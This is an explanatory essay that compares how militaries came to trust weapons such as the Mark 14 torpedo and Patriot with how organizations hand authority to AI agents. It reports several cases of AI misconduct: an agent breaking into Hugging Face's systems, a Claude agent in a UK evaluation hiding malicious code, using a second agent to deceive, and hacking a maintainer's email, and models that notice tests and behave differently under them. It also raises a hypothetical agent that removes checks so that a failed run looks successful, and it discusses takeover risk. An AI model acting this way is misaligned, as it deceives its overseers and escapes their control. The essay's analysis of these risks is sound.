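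Cutting off internet access during testing prevents a model from harming real websites, but it also prevents testers from seeing how the model behaves on them. The Navy similarly protected its practice torpedoes by running trials too gentle to reveal their faults. Anthropic will need realistic copies of websites for testing, including ones with weak security and forms that an agent should leave alone, or customers may discover the next problem first.

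### Agents as alignment researchers

AI companies also want agents to help make AI safer. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one, and designed every experiment themselves. A score of 0% meant the stronger model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as when it learns from correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% in a combined 800 hours, perhaps ten times as many as the people worked. Their computing power cost about $18,000, or about $22.50 an hour. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

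Because the project had a score, an agent could try a method, look at the result and try again. Much safety research has no such score, so someone has to decide whether a proposal is worth months of work before there are any results. Favaro and Clark write that Claude still lags well behind people at this kind of judgment, which includes choosing which problems matter and which results to trust.

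Anthropic's comparison of next steps in research sessions can't establish how quickly that gap is closing. It covered single decisions in the middle of an investigation, not the choice of what to investigate, and a copy of Claude judged which next step was better.

It therefore makes sense to let agents search for methods when people have set the goal and can check the result independently, and to keep people in charge of choosing the goals. That division could be hard to maintain because agents can produce far more proposals than experts have time to read, and a busy company will be tempted to let a model make the first selection. People would then choose only among the proposals the model had passed on.

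Safety research also competes for computing power. In one week of July, it received 6% of Anthropic's research computing and 12% of the computing that AI used when doing research itself. Both figures understate how much of the research was on safety, because Anthropic counted work that helps safety and capabilities equally as capabilities, and safety research often needs less computing. The figures also cover only one week, so they can't show a trend.

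### Who can stop a deployment

The research group Epoch AI divided the work of leading AI companies into 62 tasks and judged that AI already leads the writing and reviewing of code. It found that AI only helps people think when they decide what to release and how to divide up computing power. Managers still make the final decisions, but much of their evidence comes from the model they are judging. Claude rates how much of the research it leads, reviews the code it writes, and has judged the comparison between its own research choices and people's. Another Claude judge found that Claude Code succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months.

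Anthropic has reasons to want high numbers, since it sells Claude, and low ones, since evidence of rapid automation could trigger its own safety threshold and invite regulation. In August its public statement was more cautious about the speedup than its private report, the opposite of what we would expect if it only wanted to sell Claude. A model from another company would judge better than Claude, and having people check a random sample of the ratings would be better still.

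Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access similar to that of its own risk staff. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as the 26%. METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, so this would be a real improvement. But evaluators who can report a problem still need someone else to act on it, as Lockwood needed King and Nimitz.

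METR took no payment for its assessment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyze data. METR also depends on companies for access, so it has some reason to avoid offending them, but it criticized Anthropic's reports twice in 2026. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Lawmakers could then read the evidence that the company redacted, without revealing it to Anthropic's rivals, as long as they kept it confidential.

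## How far the wartime record applies to AI agents

Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new code 15 months after the company released Claude Code. The US Army had Patriot for about seven years before crews let it fire by itself in a war. These intervals are a poor basis for forecasting how soon organizations will give AI agents real authority, and agents differ from weapons in important ways.

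### Intervals from the cases

| Interval | Tool | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial or release to real use | Proximity fuze | Firing test, January 1942 | First aircraft shot down, January 1943 | 11 months |
| | TDR-1 drone | Test attacks, April 1942 | First combat attack, September 1944 | 29 months |
| | Predator | First flight, mid-1994 | Flights over Bosnia, summer 1995 | About 12 months |
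| | Claude Code | Release, February 2025 | Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's merged code, May 2026 | 15 months |
| Fault to correction | Mark 14 torpedo | United States enters the war, December 1941 | Last of three faults fixed, September 1943 | 22 months |
| | QH-50 drone | Joins the fleet, 1963 | Off the ships by 1971 | About 8 years |
| | Patriot | Shoots down British Tornado, March 2003 | Ban on firing without permission, after April 2, 2003 | At least 10 days |
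| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | False tip to police, July 2026 | Anthropic detects and reports it | About 2 months |
| First use to delegated authority | Patriot | Enters service, 1984 | Crews use automatic mode in war, 1991 | About 7 years |
| | Maven | Software in the field by 2018 | Commanders still approve every strike, 2026 | 8 years, not formally reached |
| | Claude at Anthropic | Release of Claude Code, February 2025 | No category of research work fully autonomous, August 2026 | 18 months, not formally reached |

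Danger alone explains little of the difference in speed. During a world war, the Navy took 29 months to get the TDR-1 from test attacks into combat, while the Predator reached Bosnia within about a year of its first flight, when nobody was threatening the United States. The intervals also depend on which dates are chosen. The fuze's would be 29 months instead of 11 if it were counted from when Tuve started work on it.

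The Army's Patriot units lost their freedom to fire within days of killing allied airmen because the failure was obvious. The QH-50's crashes were also obvious, but the Navy kept the drone for years because responsibility for it was divided.

The table probably makes organizations look faster than they are. Tools dropped during trials never reached real use, so they have no interval to count, and neither do faults that nobody has found. The cases are also mostly famous ones, and people remember a weapon because it did very well or very badly.

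The entries on delegated authority are the hardest to apply to AI agents. The fuze and the torpedo's exploder had full authority from their first shot, because nobody could step in after firing. Patriot's automatic mode went unused in combat for seven years, until Scuds arrived too fast for people to control every step. Because an emergency ended that delay, its length doesn't show how long the Army needed to learn to trust the machine. An owner who has switched off an AI agent's ability to act alone could switch it on just as abruptly in an emergency.

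### Why authority might pass quickly

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. They argue first that a company whose staff check every decision will be slower than a competitor that lets AI decide, and may eventually go out of business. AI also spreads more easily than human skill, because a person needs years to become an expert, while a company can copy a trained AI system for the cost of the computing power.

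Companies stop training people for work they expect AI to take over. Fewer people can then do that work or check it, so companies depend more on AI to do it. Something similar happened with the Patriot missile system. Its crews got less training after its apparent success in 1991, and in 2003 they weren't equipped to notice when the software was wrong.

Kulveit and colleagues think governments might not stop this process. Companies that grew rich from AI could influence policy, and a state that depended on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Economic growth could also make the loss of control harder to notice, since people might get richer while making fewer of the decisions.

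*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. The full argument does require AI that can replace people in almost every role. If progress stalled before then, companies and states would still need people, who would keep some bargaining power. But a stall would not undo earlier delegation, and Patriot crews lost their skills without any further breakthrough in the technology.

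The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects no stall. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use METR's estimates of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up, and how much of that is due to AI, to calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive model had put the probability of this happening by November below 4%.

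All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks.

The group's various methods put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. Several of these methods rely on METR's report or Anthropic's own figures, including one that extends Anthropic's measurements of how automated its work is, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The group's confidence has also been a poor guide. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that their forecasts had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them.

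These forecasts are also about what AI will be able to do, not how much authority it will have. A company could own a superhuman researcher and still make it ask permission before each experiment. The argument from competition, rather than the forecasts, suggests that the company wouldn't do this for long.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, is more worried about AI taking authority than about people handing it over. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). In an interview, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than 1% (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. These are one well-informed person's judgments,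 and there is no record of past AI takeovers to check them against.

It is easier to assess Christiano's explanation that developers might not stop because each can say someone else will go ahead if it doesn't. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano wants companies to stop training bigger, smarter models now, until they have the means to slow down later. He suspects that "our brakes are not good enough" already. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that most AI companies know people don't want AI to take charge but have no better plan for a world with superintelligence. If so, authority could pass to AI without any company intending to hand it over.

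### Why organizations might set a slower pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the case for a slower pace in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They distinguish inventing an AI method from building a useful product with it, and both from getting people to change how they work. The last step has historically taken decades. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for measured productivity. Factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines, then hire and train workers differently.

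The need for safety slows deployment further. An AI system can learn chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could only move them into harder conditions gradually. Organizations also rely on a lot of knowledge that nobody has written down, so an agent that works well in one office may have to relearn much of the job in the next.

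The essay excludes military AI, so it isn't a forecast about the Pentagon. Its observation that nobody had yet adopted AI rapidly for consequential tasks predates American forces' use of Maven and Claude to help choose targets in Iran.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, keep the main claim but expect AI to continue improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They still think AI's effects will be limited more by the speed of human and organizational change than by AI's abilities. They also describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers.

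This is a good challenge to the AI Futures forecasts, because METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks. If open-ended research is improving much more slowly, the superhuman researcher could arrive years later than forecast. But the rejected papers show only what agents could do at the time, and the three researchers plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

The two camps disagree less than it may seem. In November, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and the more skeptical Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, and Erdil put it at about 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Even a 20% chance is high enough that an organization should prepare.

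### Competition and reorganization

Narayanan and Kapoor answer the claim that competition punishes caution with the example of self-driving car companies, where it seems to have punished recklessness. Waymo was careful and became the leader, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its license and was due to shut down in 2025. They concede that the opposite happened in social media, partly because it is hard to trace a social harm to a particular product.

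Competition is more likely to reward caution when people can trace the harm. Harm caused by AI agents is currently hard to trace. The Philadelphia police, for example, could not tell that an AI model had sent them a false tip, so they had no way to hold its developer responsible.

Narayanan and Kapoor also concede to their opponents that if a person must approve everything an AI system does, usually either the person approves actions without really checking them or the system loses to a less safe competitor. They would rely instead on audits, monitoring, limits on what the system can access and automatic cutoffs. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that close oversight can keep up with work that is too fast, large and complex for people to follow. Anthropic's monitoring could support either view, since software checks every action but people read very few of the records.

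Those who expect rapid change can respond to the electricity example that an AI company has no factory to rebuild. Its work is already on computers, and agents can do some of the reorganizing. The AI Futures forecasts also require only a few companies to automate their own research, however long hospitals and ministries take to change.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deploying it rather than developing it. That argument is weak when the developer is also the user. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test in July 2026, slow adoption elsewhere did not protect Hugging Face.

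It also wouldn't stop people from deliberately misusing AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue separately that governments should build many defenses across society, because trying to keep AI from people who would misuse it depends on a single chokepoint. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* restates this argument.

### Where agents differ from weapons

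A torpedo does one job, but an agent may both fix programs and send emails, and a new version may replace it next month. The simple fielding model uses a single number for the chance that a tool works, but an agent's chance of success varies by type of task and can change with every update. An organization that has tested an agent on last year's accounts therefore knows little about how the next version will handle a supplier's complaint.

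Software is also easier to withdraw. The US government once barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. DeBardeleben (2026) reports in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that Anthropic briefly suspended both models for everyone because it could not check nationality in real time. The Navy could not have recalled its torpedoes so quickly. But users who depend on a model can't stop using it so easily. The Pentagon, for example, gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude.

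A more serious difference is that an agent may change its behavior when someone is testing it. The Mark 14 also did better in trials than in battle, but a more realistic trial would have exposed its faults. Gibbs reports Christiano's warning that AI systems can notice a test and are already adjusting to what they believe the evaluator wants. A realistic test then helps only if the agent can't tell it from real work. Good test results are therefore weaker evidence for an agent than for a torpedo, and will become weaker if agents get better at recognizing tests.

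Agents can also interfere with reports of their own failures. Christiano described a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and hid this from the code's maintainer. It then set up a second agent that posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable, and it hacked the maintainer's email. This is Christiano's account of one evaluation, as Field reports it, so it doesn't show how common such behavior is. But the problem is new, because submarine captains sometimes falsified their reports, while the torpedoes themselves could not interfere with what was reported. Companies also now use Claude to help judge Claude's work, so the tool can influence its own assessment even without deception.

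Fast feedback does not help if the first failure is irreversible. Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that humanity could not learn from a catastrophe it never recovered from. Any step that risked a permanent loss of control would therefore require a very high standard of proof, however closely people monitored it.

Some lesser failures are also permanent. If a thief copies an AI model or the method for training it, the developer can't take it back. For a similar reason, the Combined Chiefs kept the proximity fuze away from places where the enemy might recover a dud. Christiano thinks AI companies should pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. The loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe might also be permanent, but so gradual that no single event would alert people to it.

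Most of what agents do is much less dangerous. If an agent breaks some code, an engineer can restore the old version, and if it sends a mistaken email, the office can send a correction. The wartime cases are a reasonable guide to decisions like these, where a fault does limited harm and somebody is likely to notice it, but a poor guide to giving an agent control of the computers that hold its own monitoring software.

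### Accountability

When an organization gives a person authority, it relies partly on that person knowing they could lose their job, license or freedom if they misuse it. DeBardeleben, a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that AI agents lack this restraint. Engineers can retrain an agent or shut it down, but it has no career to protect and prison can't deter it.

He gives the example of an agent that has to fix a failed physics simulation. The agent could get the simulation to finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or removing the check that revealed the problem. The result would look like a success but hide a scientific error. A scientist might be tempted to do the same, but would know that colleagues could find out.

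DeBardeleben applies the argument to the attack on Hugging Face, which involved about 17,600 actions over several days. People had not directed each step, but OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced hacking, made it less likely to refuse and relied on containment that failed. He therefore thinks it is wrong to say the model "went rogue". It kept pursuing the task it had been given, and people were responsible for the conditions under which it acted.

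One reply is that legal liability is enough. Nobody punishes an autopilot, because regulators and courts can hold the manufacturer and the airline responsible. DeBardeleben partly agrees, but says liability has to lead to controls before the agent acts, or it will matter only after the damage is done. He proposes that the system suggesting an action should not be the only one to approve and audit it. The recorder Newport used to check its torpedoes' depth lacked this independence.

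Developers could also try to give agents something to lose. But an agent that cared about its survival or reputation might resist being shut down or hide its mistakes, which would make it harder to supervise.

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, compares people who use autonomous systems to dog handlers. Like the system, a dog isn't accountable for what it does, but its handler is, so responsibility remains clear. Wood also distinguishes trust in a machine's performance from moral trust. A weapon may find and hit vehicles very reliably while taking no account of civilians nearby, so people can't judge from its hit rate whether it will hold back when it should.

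The comparison works best when one person knows one system well. It is much weaker at Anthropic, where tens of thousands of agents may be working at once. Nobody can know that many agents the way a handler knows a dog, and the next update may change them.

The wartime record also shows that accountability can lead people to hide what they did. Submarine captains concealed that they had disabled the magnetic exploder because they feared punishment. An AI agent has no career to protect, but the one in the British evaluation still hid its actions, apparently because discovery would have stopped it from finishing the task. Organizations therefore can't assume that agents will report failures more honestly than people do.

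### Agents in civilian government

Civilian governments are also starting to use agents. DeBardeleben writes that organizations increasingly give them operational work, such as routing an alert, changing a computer's configuration or submitting a job, in scientific computing of the kind done at national laboratories like his own. He thinks the controls should depend on what the agent can change and how hard the change would be to undo. An agent that can alter a simulation and run it needs many more controls than one that only summarizes logs.

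In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a minister and said it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders, to prevent corruption. Diella was already in use as an assistant on the government's website, where it helped people obtain official documents, but it did not yet award contracts. The decree that created the post made Rama responsible for setting up the virtual minister and for how it functioned, which is roughly Wood's solution with the prime minister as the handler.

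Michigan gave a program final authority, though it was an older kind of automated system and not an AI agent. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud, often without anyone reviewing the finding. The agency could then demand heavy penalties and seize wages and tax refunds. The state later reviewed 22,427 findings that the software had made on its own and found that 93% were wrong.

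The error lasted about 22 months, as long as the Navy took to fix its torpedoes. Many of the accused knew they had done nothing wrong, but officials expect people who committed fraud to deny it too. The agency could have found the problem much sooner by having staff investigate ten randomly chosen findings, since about nine would have been wrong.
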